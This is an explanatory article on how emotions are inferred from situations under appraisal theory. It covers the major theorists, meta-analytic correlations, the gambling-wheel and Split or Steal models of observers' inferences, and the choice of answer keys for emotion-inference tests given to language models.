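# How well large language models infer emotions from situations, judged by appraisal theory

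## What does appraisal theory say about which emotion an event will cause?

Emotion inference means working out what a person feels from an account of what has happened to them. Appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories, tries to explain why an event causes one emotion rather than another. Researchers use it to design tests of emotion inference and to judge the answers, and since 2023 they have given these tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

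Suppose a storm cancels the last ferry of the evening to an island. Ruth is sad because she was taking her mother to a family reunion there. Daniel is relieved because he was on his way to a meeting at which he expected to lose his job. To make a good guess about what either of them feels, an observer has to know why they were travelling as well as what happened.

In a test of emotion inference, the test-taker reads a vignette, a short written story about an event, and names the emotion of the experiencer, the person to whom the event happens. Human readers who make that judgement are called observers. The task differs from emotion recognition because the vignette leaves the emotion out. In emotion recognition, the test-taker identifies an emotion that is already expressed, such as in the words "I was heartbroken" or a photograph of a tearful face. Emotion inference also differs from asking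 a language model how it would feel on the quay, since the answer would describe the model, if it described anything, and not Ruth.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeating this prediction. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. In a typical test, the prompt contains the vignette, a question about the experiencer's emotion, and sometimes a list of emotions to choose from. The model may answer immediately or first write out its reasoning, which researchers call chain-of-thought. For Ruth, this reasoning could be a few lines about what she wanted and who, if anyone, was to blame.

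### From appraisals to emotions

An appraisal is a person's evaluation of what an event means for them, such as "this was unfair" or "I could not have prevented it". Appraisal theorists hold that these evaluations determine which emotion follows, so two people who evaluate the same event differently will feel differently about it. The idea goes back to Aristotle. Reisenzein (2006) calls Magda Arnold the pioneer of the approach in modern psychology and gives Richard Lazarus most of the credit for popularising it. From about 1980, several psychologists drew up detailed lists of the evaluations that matter, working independently according to Scherer (1997).

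An appraisal dimension is a scale on which a person evaluates an event. Lists of these dimensions differ in length and wording. *Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions* (Yeo and Ong, 2024) condensed them into 24 dimensions, each with a question and a nine-point scale. The question for goal congruence is how far the situation was consistent with what the person wanted. Accountability has three questions, about how far the person, other people or objects, and circumstances beyond anyone's control were responsible for causing the situation. Control also has three, about who or what was controlling events as they happened. Certainty is how sure the person was about what was going on. Other dimensions cover pleasantness, fairness, threat, irretrievable loss and the ability to cope with the consequences.

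A person can be accountable for an event without having control over it. *From Appraisal to Emotion* (Ellsworth and Smith, 1988) gives the example of a driver who forgets to set the brakes on a San Francisco hill. The driver is responsible for what happens next but has no power to stop it.

An emotion corresponds to a pattern across several dimensions. Sadness, anger, guilt and fear go with events that hinder what a person wants, and they differ largely in who or what is accountable for the event. Pride, gratitude and relief go with events that help. The table gives the usual pattern for each of these seven emotions, with a version of Ruth's evening that fits it.

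| Emotion | Goal congruence | Accountability | What else marks it | Ruth's evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Low | Circumstances | A loss, with little control | The storm has cancelled the ferry |
| Anger | Low | Another person | Unfairness | The taxi driver stopped to run an errand, and the ferry has left |
| Guilt | Low | Oneself | Harm to someone else | Ruth misread the timetable, and her mother will miss the reunion |
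| Fear | Under threat | Circumstances | An uncertain outcome | The storm is building, and the ferry company has not decided |
| Relief | High | Circumstances | A threat that has passed | The storm turns away, and the ferry sails |
| Gratitude | High | Another person | A benefit received | A fisherman takes the two of them across |
| Pride | High | Oneself | An achievement | Ruth finds a route through another port and gets her mother there |

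When the ferry is cancelled, Ruth cannot reach the island as she wanted, and nobody is at fault, so appraisal theory predicts sadness. If her goal and her loss stay the same but the taxi driver is accountable, the theory predicts anger. If Ruth herself is accountable, it predicts guilt. If the storm is still the cause but the company has yet to decide whether to cancel, the loss is possible rather than certain, and the theory predicts fear instead of sadness. If the ferry sails after all, the event is congruent with her goal, and the theory predicts relief. It also predicts gratitude if the fisherman gets the credit, and pride if Ruth does. Daniel is relieved by the same cancellation because his goal is different.

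The steps in the table are less separate than they look. If Ruth misread the timetable, she could have read it correctly, so making her accountable also raises her past control. Appraisals change together like this in real events and in the vignettes that researchers write. A researcher can still use such a table to fix an answer for each story in advance, called the theory label, but whether that label should count as the right answer is a separate question.

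### The main versions of the theory

Before the appraisal lists appeared, studies of the dimensions of emotional experience had reliably found only two, pleasantness and arousal. These separate anger from fear poorly, since both are unpleasant and high in arousal. In 1985, Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth proposed eight dimensions: pleasantness, anticipated effort, attentional activity (how much the event calls for attention), certainty, responsibility, control, legitimacy (fairness) and perceived obstacle. They asked people to recall experiences of 15 emotions and rate how they had seen each situation at the time.

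Those ratings yielded six independent dimensions. Four were pleasantness, effort, attention and certainty, as proposed. People's ratings of responsibility and control were closely related, so two other dimensions replaced them, one running from oneself to other people and the other from human control to impersonal circumstances. Ellsworth and Smith later summarised the results as showing that almost every emotion had a distinctive combination of appraisals, although shame looked very like guilt, and anger very like contempt. Pleasantness explained more of the variation across all 15 emotions than any other dimension, but it did little to distinguish pleasant emotions from one another, or unpleasant ones from one another. Agency was the important dimension among the unpleasant emotions. Shame and guilt went with seeing oneself as the agent; anger, contempt and disgust with seeing someone else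 as the agent; and sadness, and to a lesser extent fear, with seeing circumstances in control. Fear also stood out for its uncertainty.

In a 1987 study, Smith and Ellsworth turned from remembered emotions to live ones, questioning students just before a midterm exam and again when the grades came back. Most students reported a blend of two or more emotions, especially before the exam, and each emotion was associated with fewer appraisals than in the recall study. Anger still involved unpleasantness and another person's agency, but was no longer associated with effort or certainty. They concluded that some appraisals are central to an emotion, while others only tend to accompany typical cases of it.

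To test this, Ellsworth and Smith reversed the procedure in 1988. They asked 240 Stanford undergraduates to recall an unpleasant experience that fitted one of ten appraisals, such as someone else being responsible for what was happening, or events being beyond anyone's control. The instructions contained no emotion words. The students wrote about drunk-driving arrests, break-ups and a friend's suicide, then rated their appraisals on 19 scales and their feelings on 25 adjectives. Anger, guilt and sadness varied with agency and situational control as they had predicted. The certainty and attention conditions did not produce the predicted differences, which casts doubt on the step from sadness to fear in Ruth's evening, because that step depends on certainty.

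Nico Frijda, a Dutch psychologist, thought that a list of appraisals left out half of what distinguishes emotions. He added action readiness, a person's felt urge, or lack of any urge, to change their relationship to something. According to *Emotion in Action*, a later theoretical synthesis that builds on Frijda, the appraisal of an event sets off a state of readiness, which then gives behaviour its purpose. In *Emotion is for doing*, Fontaine and Scherer drew 16 kinds of readiness from Frijda's theory, including approach, avoidance, rejection, antagonism, submission and helplessness.

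In one of the studies that Frijda (1987) reports, people remembered or imagined an experience of each of 30 emotions and rated it on 16 modes of action readiness. They agreed closely about which modes belonged to which emotion, and particular appraisal patterns correlated strongly with particular modes. *Relations among emotion, appraisal, and emotional action readiness* (Frijda, Kuipers and ter Schure, 1989) followed with two studies of 32 emotional states, in which participants recalled instances of each state and filled in questionnaires on both appraisal and readiness. Appraisals predicted readiness, but each also helped to distinguish the emotions partly independently of the other. Readiness could help to separate anger from contempt, for example. An angry person and a contemptuous one may evaluate an insult in much the same way, but the angry person wants to confront the offender and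 the contemptuous one wants nothing to do with him. A line about what Ruth feels like doing to the taxi driver therefore gives an observer evidence about her emotion that her appraisals alone do not.

Ira Roseman built a more compact system, in which combinations of five appraisals determine the emotion. Two of them together make an outcome good or bad. One is whether the person is pursuing something rewarding or avoiding something unpleasant, and the other is whether that thing is present or absent. The remaining three are probability, legitimacy and agency. The first two appraisals distinguish joy, which comes from getting a reward, from relief, which comes from escaping something unpleasant. A single scale of goal congruence misses this difference because both outcomes are good. In Roseman's first test, described by Roseman, Spindel and Jose (1990), each of the five appraisals had a significant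 effect on people's emotion ratings, and the overall pattern matched the predictions.

Klaus Scherer's Component Process Model puts the appraisals in a sequence. A person first registers whether an event is new, pleasant and relevant, then what caused it and what it means for their goals, then whether they can cope with it, and last whether it fits their own and society's standards. The emotion changes with each check, and again if the person re-evaluates. Ruth might feel alarm at the notice, then anger at the company, then sadness once she has looked out at the waves. In this view, words such as "anger" name common stretches of a continuous process, so a test that allows only one word for a whole evening will always miss part of that process.

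The systems often use different terms for similar dimensions. The handbook chapter *Appraisal Processes in Emotion* (2003) treats Frijda's "change", Scherer's "novelty" and Smith and Ellsworth's "attentional activity" as versions of one dimension, and does the same with valence and pleasantness. The theorists disagree less about what Ruth would feel towards the taxi driver than about how many dimensions there are and whether these operate in order.

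### How strong are the links?

Yeo and Ong's meta-analysis, *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions* (2024), was the first study to pool the evidence on how appraisals relate to emotions. It combines 2,634 effect sizes from 309 studies and covers 47 appraisals, 63 emotions and affective states, and 853 pairings of the two. Of the pairings that theorists had predicted, 75.0% were statistically significant, with an average correlation of .33. Many pairings that nobody had predicted were also significant, with an average correlation of .27.

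A correlation of .33 is respectable by the standards of psychology, but it means that one appraisal alone accounts for about a ninth of the variation in an emotion. The theory links emotions to patterns of appraisals, so this doesn't refute it. Still, a single detail in a story should make an emotion more or less likely and rarely determine it.

The next table gives the average correlations Yeo and Ong report for the seven emotions, with the number of studies in brackets. An asterisk marks a correlation that could be due to chance.

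| Emotion | Goal congruence | Accountability, as the theory assigns it | Another relevant appraisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −.31 (21) | Another person: .37 (49) | Fairness: −.39 (31) |
| Guilt | −.29 (6) | Oneself: .41 (21) | Own control: −.05* (8) |
| Sadness | −.31 (9) | Circumstances: .13 (3) | Loss: .42 (6) |
| Fear | −.11* (8) | Circumstances: .18 (3) | Threat: .47 (25) |
| Pride | .48 (5) | Oneself: .39 (10) | Own control: .28 (13) |
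| Relief | .45 (4) | Circumstances: −.03* (2) | Easing of threat: .69 (1) |
| Gratitude | .43 (5) | Another person: .26 (8) | Oneself accountable: .18 (10) |

Among the links tested in more than ten studies, the strongest is between goal congruence and joy, with a correlation of .56. A few correlations from single studies are higher, such as the .69 for relief. Some predictions have not held up. Smith and Ellsworth expected fear to go with another person's accountability, but the correlation across 12 studies is .07. Certainty should go with anger, but the average correlation across 14 studies is −.16, which is in the wrong direction and could be chance. The correlation between anger and whether the person expected the event is .00 across five studies.

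How well an appraisal distinguishes emotions depends less on the size of its correlations than on whether it correlates with one emotion or several. Accountability distinguishes them well. Holding another person responsible correlates .37 with anger, .11 with sadness, .07 with fear and −.01 with guilt, while holding oneself responsible correlates .41 with guilt and only .05 with anger. Threat is less distinctive. It has the highest correlation with fear, but it also correlates .37 with anger and .35 with sadness, presumably because most unpleasant events involve some threat. Certainty should separate fear from sadness but does not, since it correlates −.28 with fear and −.29 with sadness. Together with the null result of 1988, these correlations make the distinction between sadness and fear the least secure in Ruth's table, and the distinctions between anger, guilt and sadness the most secure.

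Results also vary widely around these averages. The true correlation between anger and another person's accountability has a mean of .37 and a standard deviation of .24 across studies, so a new study in a new setting could reasonably find anything from almost zero to about .7.

### Objections and replies

Most of this evidence comes from people describing their own past. Someone who recalls being angry knows that anger is supposed to involve blame, and may report blaming someone because of that knowledge rather than from memory. If so, the correlations reflect a shared idea of anger much more than what causes it.

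Theorists have answered with other methods. In *Appraisal-emotion relationships in daily life*, Nezlek, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2008) had 33 people record their appraisals and emotions nine times a day for two weeks, which left little time for memory to distort the reports. The appraisal-emotion pairings that the theory predicts were stronger than other pairings. Smith and Lazarus (1993) varied the appraisals themselves. Participants imagined being in a scenario designed to produce anger or sadness, which then continued in a way designed to produce anger, guilt, fear or sadness. The results supported the predictions for anger, guilt and fear. Support was weaker for sadness, partly because the story had failed to change the relevant appraisals.

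Experiments are scarce, and their results do not always agree with those of correlational studies. In the comparison by Yeo and Ong, 43 of the 49 studies linking anger to another person's accountability are correlational, and the six experiments give a similar result. Three experiments on self-accountability and guilt found a markedly stronger link than the correlational studies did. In 26 correlational studies, people who felt more in control were slightly less angry (−.19), but the four experiments point in the opposite direction. A researcher who varies control in a vignette therefore cannot firmly predict its effect on anger.

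Imagined scenarios only partly resolve the original worry, because people can also use their common knowledge of anger when answering them. This is a smaller problem for the study of inference than for the study of emotion, because an observer reading about Ruth has little except common knowledge to rely on. Desmond Ong and others have a separate account of how observers use that knowledge.

*Dimensions of Cognitive Appraisal in Emotion* points out that a study with ready-made scales can find only the dimensions its designers thought of, and may offer participants dimensions that play no part in their own thinking. The study therefore used the repertory grid, a technique in which people compare events and say in their own words how they differ. Some of the dimensions theorists had proposed never appeared, but those that emerged were broadly similar to the theorists', so the theorists' lists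 are not just a product of their questionnaires. A statistical procedure using scales built from the participants' dimensions assigned 64% of individual emotion ratings to the right emotion.

There is an older dispute about whether appraisals cause emotions. In 1980 Robert Zajonc argued that feeling comes before the perceptual and cognitive work that is supposed to produce it, since people can like or dislike something before they have had time to think about it. Kappas (2006), in *Appraisals are direct, immediate, intuitive, and unwitting…and some are reflective…*, replies that such critics have misread the theory, because an appraisal need not be a deliberate thought. Ruth, for example, can appraise the cancellation as bad for her without reasoning it through.

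Frijda, writing from within the field, objected that blame may be part of what being angry consists of rather than a cause of anger. Ellsworth, in *Appraisal Theory*, accepts this distinction and agrees with Frijda that what counts as a cause depends on what one takes an emotion to be. If an emotion is a separate state that switches on, its cause must come before it. If it is a process that keeps changing along many dimensions, an appraisal can be part of the process and still cause later changes in it, because whatever is salient at one moment affects how the person sees the next. The second view is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test.

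Constructionists such as Lisa Feldman Barrett and James Russell go further and deny that anger or fear is a distinct state with its own characteristic trigger. They think a person starts with a general feeling, more or less pleasant and more or less agitated, and makes it into anger by applying a concept of anger learned from language and culture. Appraisals would then describe the experience of anger. Scherer and Ellsworth can accept part of this, because they also treat emotion as continuous and its names as approximate. The two sides still disagree about whether appraisals help produce the emotion before the person applies the concept. This disagreement matters more for a theory of emotion than for predicting which word Ruth will use, because both sides expect "anger" to go with blame.

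The most recent challenge concerns whether the patterns hold in every area of life. *The limits of appraisals theory for political emotions* (2026) reports two surveys in the United States in which participants recalled an emotional experience, either from politics or from life in general. They named the emotion and rated the event on 18 appraisal dimensions. Statistical models predicted the family of the emotion from these ratings with high accuracy for life in general, but did consistently worse on negative emotions about politics, because anger, anxiety, despair and guilt had overlapping appraisal profiles.

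The study of political emotions concludes that they need a framework that takes their context into account. Appraisal theory might still hold if political events evoke blends of emotions, which a model that must choose one emotion family would inevitably have trouble classifying. In the 1987 exam study, most students felt several emotions at once, and the separate patterns were still visible. This defense works only if people with overlapping appraisals also report mixed emotions. Both surveys, like most earlier research, relied on recall.

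## How do people work out what someone else feels about an event?

An observer on the quay cannot see how Ruth evaluates the cancelled ferry, and has to infer her emotion. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, proposed that observers do this with a lay theory of emotion, which is everyday knowledge about what causes emotions and how people behave when they have them. Nobody could memorise the emotional result of every possible event, so Ong and his co-authors suppose that an observer reduces an event to a few features that matter for emotion, much as the experiencer does in appraisal theory. Spilling a coffee, missing a bus and falling off a bicycle are different events, but each is an unexpected loss, and an observer who recognises this can expect similar feelings after all three.

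A lay theory of emotion can be wrong about what people actually feel. Observers may rely on features of an event that don't affect the person's emotions, or overlook features that do. The experiments in this section measure how well a formal model predicts observers' judgements, but don't test whether those judgements are correct.

### The gambling wheel

Ong and colleagues tested their proposal using events with features they could measure exactly. They showed 100 online participants a stick figure with a name such as Bob, who spun a wheel with three sectors and won the sum marked on the sector where it stopped. Each participant watched ten spins and, after each one, rated on nine-point scales how happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful, disgusted, content and disappointed the player felt.

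The game makes it clear what Bob wants and what he could expect, which are usually hard to know about another person. He wants as much money as he can get, and the wheel shows the chance of each prize. His expected win is the sum of each prize multiplied by its chance. The prediction error is what he won minus his expected win.

Suppose a wheel pays $25, $60 or $100, and Bob wins $60. If the chances of those amounts are .8, .1 and .1, his expected win is .8 × 25 + .1 × 60 + .1 × 100 = $36, so $60 is better than expected, with a prediction error of +$24. If the chances are .1, .1 and .8, the expected win is $88.50, so the same $60 is worse than expected, with a prediction error of −$28.50.

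For each emotion, the researchers fitted an equation to the participants' ratings. The one for happiness is:

happiness = 4.515 + 0.0386 × win + 0.0350 × PE − 0.0177 × |PE|

Here "win" is the amount won in dollars, PE is the prediction error, and |PE| is the size of that error regardless of sign. Including both PE and |PE| lets good and bad surprises have different effects. Each dollar above expectation adds 0.0173 points of happiness (0.0350 − 0.0177), while each dollar below it takes away 0.0527 (0.0350 + 0.0177), about three times as much. Economists call this asymmetry loss aversion, and the participants evidently expected Bob to show it.

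Putting Bob's $60 into the fitted equations for five of the emotions gives these predicted ratings:

| | Wheel that mostly pays $25 | Wheel that mostly pays $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected win | $36 | $88.50 |
| Prediction error | +$24 | −$28.50 |
| Happiness | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Disappointment | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Sadness | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Anger | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Surprise | 5.8 | 5.3 |

Surprise is fairly high for both wheels because $60 was unlikely on either. Participants also attributed more anger to players who won less than expected. This is odd because, under appraisal theory, Bob has no reason to be angry when nobody is accountable for where the wheel stops. An anger rating of 3.0 is still low, and some participants may have used the anger scale to record general displeasure.

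Ong and colleagues tried four other predictors: how far the win fell below the wheel's top prize, how far it exceeded the lowest prize, how unlikely the winning sector was, and whether the pointer had stopped close to a neighbouring sector. They dropped all four because they did little to improve predictions of most emotions, although the first three helped predict surprise.

The effect of near misses reappeared only when the researchers pooled 3,048 judgements from 690 people across three experiments, and then only for happiness. If the pointer stops at the very edge of the $60 sector, next to $100, the predicted happiness is 0.13 points lower than if it stops in the middle, which is roughly the effect of winning $2 less.

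The eight ratings were also correlated. A single scale from unpleasant to pleasant accounted for 59% of the variation in them, and a second, roughly the intensity of feeling, accounted for another 16%. Two scales may not be enough for emotions in general, because Bob makes no decisions and deals with no one, so the game has nothing that would distinguish anger, guilt and gratitude from one another.

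### From the emotion back to the event

The lay theory in Ong and colleagues' account is a chain of causes. An outcome, seen in the light of what the person wants, produces an emotion, and the emotion produces facial expressions, words and actions:

outcome → appraisal → emotion → expression

Forward inference follows the arrows, from the event to the emotion. Backward inference goes against them, as when someone finds a friend in tears and wonders what has happened. If observers have a real theory, rather than a list of events with an emotion attached to each, the same knowledge should serve in both directions. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning from effects to causes, specifies how:

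P(o | e) = P(e | o) × P(o) / P(e)

The letter o stands for an outcome and e for an emotion. P(e | o) is the probability of the emotion given the outcome, which is the forward inference. P(o) is how probable the outcome was before the observer knew anything about the emotion. P(e) is the overall probability of the emotion, and dividing by it makes the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. The result, P(o | e), is the probability of the outcome given the emotion.

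Suppose Bob's wheel is the one that mostly pays $25, and an observer cannot see where it stopped but learns that he is delighted. The observer thinks the chance of delight is .1 after winning $25, .5 after $60 and .9 after $100. Multiplying these by the chances of the three outcomes (.8, .1 and .1) gives .08, .05 and .09. Their sum, .22, is P(e), and dividing each product by it gives probabilities of .36, .23 and .41. The best guess is now $100, although its chance was only .1 beforehand. But $25 is almost as probable, because it was so likely to begin with.

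In the second experiment, a grey square hid the result of each spin. The 122 participants saw the player's eight emotions on sliders and judged how likely each of the three outcomes was. To predict their judgements, the researchers put the equations from the first experiment into Bayes' rule and used the sector sizes as P(o). They fitted only one number to the new data, an allowance for noise. The predictions correlated .81 with the participants' judgements. Judgements from two random halves of the participants correlated .90 with each other, so the model came fairly close to the best any model could do.

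This is good evidence that people's forward and backward inferences fit together, but it does not show that anyone multiplies probabilities in their head. The model is an ideal observer, which means it specifies the conclusions that follow from a person's assumptions without describing the mental process that reaches them.

### Adding a face or a word

Observers often see a reaction as well as an event, and the two may conflict, as when an athlete weeps on winning a gold medal. Psychologists have disagreed about whether people trust the face or the situation. In the model of Ong and colleagues, neither has a fixed priority:

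P(e | o, f) ∝ P(e | o) × P(e | f) / P(e)

Here f is the facial expression, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The observer multiplies the probability of the emotion given the outcome by its probability given the face. Both probabilities already reflect how common the emotion is, so the observer divides by P(e) to avoid counting that twice. The formula assumes that the outcome affects the face only through the emotion.

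Suppose Bob can only be pleased or displeased, and the two are equally common. The wheel alone suggests a .7 chance that he is pleased, and his deep frown alone suggests .1. Multiplying gives .7 × .1 = .07 for pleased and .3 × .9 = .27 for displeased. Dividing each by their sum gives .21 and .79, so Bob is probably displeased. If his expression is instead hard to read and suggests .45, the chance that he is pleased is .66, close to what the wheel suggested. The more informative cue has more influence on the result, whether it is the wheel or his expression.

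In a third experiment, 465 participants judged how players felt from the outcome, from one of 18 computer-generated faces, or from a random pairing of the two. For the pairings, the combined rule's predictions correlated .81 with the ratings, compared with .73 for predictions from the face alone and .69 for those from the outcome alone. When face and outcome conflicted, participants leaned towards the more positive cue. The rule reproduced this without adjustment, because ratings of positive cues shown alone had varied less, which made those cues more informative.

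A fourth experiment replaced the faces with exclamations such as "awesome", "meh" and "dang". The combined rule again gave the highest correlation, .73 against .67 for the outcome alone, but its average error was not significantly smaller. The pairing of "dang" with one large win explains part of the difficulty. Participants rated the player's happiness at 2.66 on average when they saw only the word, 8.18 when they saw only the win, and 8.75 when they saw both, presumably because they then heard "dang" as an exclamation of delight. The rule multiplies in what the word suggests by itself, so it cannot treat a word that suggests unhappiness on its own as a sign of happiness, and such remarks are common in written stories.

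### Working out what the person wants

Bob's goal was clear, but most observers have to work out what a person wants, and they can use the person's actions as evidence. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) modeled this process using a game from the British television show *Golden Balls*.

In Split or Steal, two contestants, say Arthur and Bella, talk in front of an audience and then each secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant who cared only about money would always steal, because stealing never pays less than splitting and sometimes pays twice as much. On the show, about half of the contestants chose to split. An observer who sees Arthur split therefore learns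 that he cares about more than money, and will use this to predict his reaction.

Houlihan and colleagues showed 554 people a photograph of a player, the size of the pot and both choices, and asked how strongly the player would feel each of 20 emotions. The predictions depended on how the player had behaved as well as on what he won:

| Arthur | Bella | Arthur receives | Emotions observers expected more than if Arthur had chosen differently |
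|---|---|---|---|
| Splits | Splits | Half the pot | Relief, gratitude |
| Steals | Splits | The whole pot | Guilt |
| Splits | Steals | Nothing | Envy |
| Steals | Steals | Nothing | Regret |

To explain these judgements, the model first works backwards from Arthur's choice to his preferences. It treats him as someone who usually, though not always, picks the option that is worth more to him:

value of a result = w₁ × money − w₂ × unfair gain − w₃ × unfair loss

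"Unfair gain" is how much more Arthur receives than Bella, and "unfair loss" is how much less. The three weights, w₁ to w₃, run from 0 to 1 and represent how much he cares about each. Arthur can't know what Bella will do, so the value of splitting is an average over her two choices, weighted by how likely he thinks each is. Three more weights cover his reputation, because he also cares whether the audience will think him greedy, fair or easy to exploit.

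Bayes' rule then runs this backwards:

P(w, b | a) ∝ P(a | w, b) × P(w, b)

Here a is Arthur's choice, w is his set of weights, and b is his belief about what Bella will do. The model compares many combinations of w and b and favours those that would probably have led Arthur to choose as he did. If he splits, the model infers that he dislikes taking more than his share, probably expected Bella to split too, and cares less about money than a player who steals. A separate group of observers drew much the same conclusions when asked about players' motives.

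Once the model has Arthur's preferences and expectations, it can compute his appraisals of the result. It calculates how much the result is worth to him, how that compares with what he expected, how much better or worse off he would be if he had chosen differently, and how much better or worse off he would be if Bella had. The last two comparisons partly capture accountability. If Arthur splits and Bella steals, he would have had half the pot if she had split too. Guilt and regret depend more on what he could have done.

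In the last step, the model turns appraisals into emotion words. The researchers fitted the links between the two to ratings from the 554 observers, rather than taking them from an appraisal theorist's table, and each of the 20 emotions got its own pattern. Gratitude, for example, rises when Bella could have taken the whole pot but did not, and it rises further if Arthur particularly hates doing worse than others.

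For the test, another 1,512 observers rated 20 new players, each presented with a photograph and a short description such as "Software engineer at Google". Houlihan and colleagues compared the full model with two simpler ones. One did not update its estimate of a player's preferences from his choice, and the other assumed that players cared only about money. The scores in the table measure agreement with the observers, where 1 is a perfect match.

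| Model | Agreement on the emotions | Agreement on how each player differs from a typical one |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | .854 | .439 |
| No inference from the player's choice | .762 | .089 |
| Money only | .663 | .116 |

The money-only model failed on envy, guilt, gratitude and respect, as one would expect, but also on joy. Observers predicted about as much joy for a player who shared the pot as for one who stole all of it, although the player who stole won twice as much.

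Inferring preferences improves the score in the first column only modestly, but it matters much more for telling one player from another. A model can score .762 without it, presumably because the two choices and the sum won largely determine the emotions. Observers expected the software engineer to feel more envy than a city councilman whose partner had also stolen the pot, because they thought the engineer cared more about being taken advantage of. The researchers gave the model other observers' ratings of what each player cared about and expected, rather than having it deduce these from the player's job.

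The model also leaves out hope and fear, because it covers only reactions to a known result. It was designed for a game with four possible endings, so a new kind of event would need different weights and comparisons. It explains little of what observers do once they can see the player's face. Houlihan (2022), in a doctoral thesis on the same kind of televised game, found that observers' ideas of what a player is likely to feel guide how they interpret the player's expression.

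### From a story to its appraisals

Most accounts of an event do not list the possible outcomes and their values. *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features* (Skerry and Saxe, 2015) used 200 short stories, each designed to suggest one of 20 emotions without naming it. In one, an airline loses a traveller's camping gear, keeps her waiting at the airport for two nights and then refuses to compensate her. In another, Naomi has been falling behind at work when her company announces heavy payroll cuts. The story ends the next day, when her boss asks her into his office and tells her to close the door.

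Readers choosing among the 20 emotions picked the intended one 65% of the time, against 5% for guessing. Other participants rated the stories on 38 features that Skerry and Saxe had derived from appraisal theory, such as whether someone had caused the situation on purpose. A statistical classifier trained on some of the stories labeled others correctly 57% of the time using only these ratings. It did reliably worse when it had only ratings of pleasantness and arousal, or of six basic emotions such as anger and fear. A single pleasantness scale therefore seems to have dominated the wheel ratings more because gambling is a narrow kind of situation than because people think about emotions that way in general.

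Skerry and Saxe also had 22 people read the stories in a brain scanner. Patterns of activity in regions that people use to reason about other minds distinguished the 20 emotions better than chance. In two parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, emotions with similar event features produced similar patterns. The 38 features matched those patterns better than did pleasantness and arousal or the words the stories had in common. The correlations were modest, at .28 and .21, but they make it less likely that the features are only a convenient way to describe people's answers.

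However, the classifier received only numerical ratings from people who had read the stories and judged features such as whether someone had acted on purpose or whether a goal was at stake. These people may have inferred the emotion first and rated the features to fit, in which case the 57% would overstate the support for the theory.

No sentence about Naomi states an appraisal. To see the event as a threat with an uncertain outcome, a reader has to know that payroll cuts can cost people their jobs, that someone who is behind with her work is a likely candidate, that bosses close doors to deliver bad news, and that she almost certainly wants to stay. Ong and colleagues avoided this inference by calculating the features from the wheel. Houlihan and colleagues avoided it by reducing each event to two choices and a sum of money, and they acknowledge that most social situations are much harder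 to break down. Language models have to make this inference whenever they read a vignette. Researchers have since built tests for them based on all three designs.

People have to learn how to work out what someone else feels. Doan, Ong and Wu (2024), in *Emotion understanding as third-person appraisals*, propose that children gradually build an intuitive theory of emotion structured much like appraisal theory. As they grow, they get better at evaluating a situation from someone else's point of view, on one appraisal dimension after another, and using the result to understand that person's feelings. Similarly, according to Peking University's *From Faces to Feelings* (2025), children between five and ten come to rely less on how a facial expression looks and more on what they have learned about emotions.

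Doan and colleagues propose a framework for organising research on children, but it does not specify how a child gets from a particular sentence to a particular appraisal. General knowledge of emotions would not be enough for that step. A five-year-old may understand that people are frightened when something bad might happen, and still have no idea why Naomi would mind about the door.

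## What counts as the right answer in a test of emotion inference?

Suppose a language model reads that Ruth and her mother missed the last ferry because their taxi driver stopped to run an errand, and it answers that Ruth feels angry. Of the observers who read the same story, 60% say she feels sad, 20% angry, 15% guilty and 5% afraid. Ruth herself says she felt guilty, because she had decided against an earlier ferry. A researcher could mark the model's answer against any of four keys:

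| Answer key | What a match with it measures | Key for this story | Is "anger" right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory label | Whether the answer follows from appraisal theory | Anger | Yes |
| Experiencer's report | Whether the answer fits what the person says she felt | Guilt | No |
| Majority answer | Whether the answer is the commonest human reading | Sadness | No |
| Full spread of observers' answers | Whether the model's answers vary as people's do | 60, 20, 15 and 5% | For one observer in five |

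The theory label is the only answer key a researcher can fix before asking anyone. It is also the easiest to use in an experiment, because changing who is to blame in a story changes the correct answer in a known way. But its accuracy depends on the theory, whose links between appraisals and emotions are only moderately strong on average, and studies that compare theory labels with majority answers find that the two differ. Many researchers therefore design the stories from the theory but use human judgments to score the answers. Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, generated 1,280 scenarios that systematically varied appraisals, outcomes, emotions and expressions, and compared three models' responses with those of 567 people.

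The experiencer's report comes closest to what the test is meant to measure, but the story may leave out whatever determined the emotion. The version above doesn't mention an earlier ferry, so no reader could be expected to answer "guilt". An answer that differs from the experiencer's report is therefore not always a mistake in reasoning.

The majority answer is the reading people share, so it is a natural answer key for studying the lay theory of emotion. But if 60% of observers choose it, it treats the other 40% as wrong. The full spread of answers includes the minority views, but measuring it takes many observers. With five per story, each person counts for 20%, and a view held by 5% of people will usually not show up. To compare a model with the spread, researchers have to ask it the same question many times and see how its answers vary.

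### Writers and readers in crowd-enVENT

Few datasets contain both the experiencer's report and observers' answers. The best-known one is crowd-enVENT, which Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022), in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, built from 6,600 short descriptions of real events. They gave each writer one of 12 emotions, or "no emotion", and asked the writer to describe an event that had made them feel that way by completing a sentence such as "I felt anger when…". The writer then rated, from 1 to 5, how much each of 21 appraisal statements applied, such as "The event was caused by my own behavior." When too many people wrote about births and exams, the researchers barred the most common topics.

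For 1,200 of the descriptions, the researchers replaced the emotion words with dots and showed each text to five new people. These readers put themselves in the writer's place, chose one of the 13 labels and rated the same 21 statements. The readers whose appraisal ratings came closest to the writers' earned a bonus.

A reader chose the writer's emotion 50% of the time, and two readers of the same text agreed with each other 52% of the time. This is roughly what one would expect if the writer's emotion were drawn from the same distribution as the readers' answers. Agreement among observers can be a much worse guide to the truth than this. In a study of facial expressions by the psychologist Paul Ekman, which Troiano and colleagues recount, Japanese observers agreed among themselves 79% of the time but were right about what the person in the picture felt only 57% of the time. For American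 observers, the figures were 86% and 62%. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

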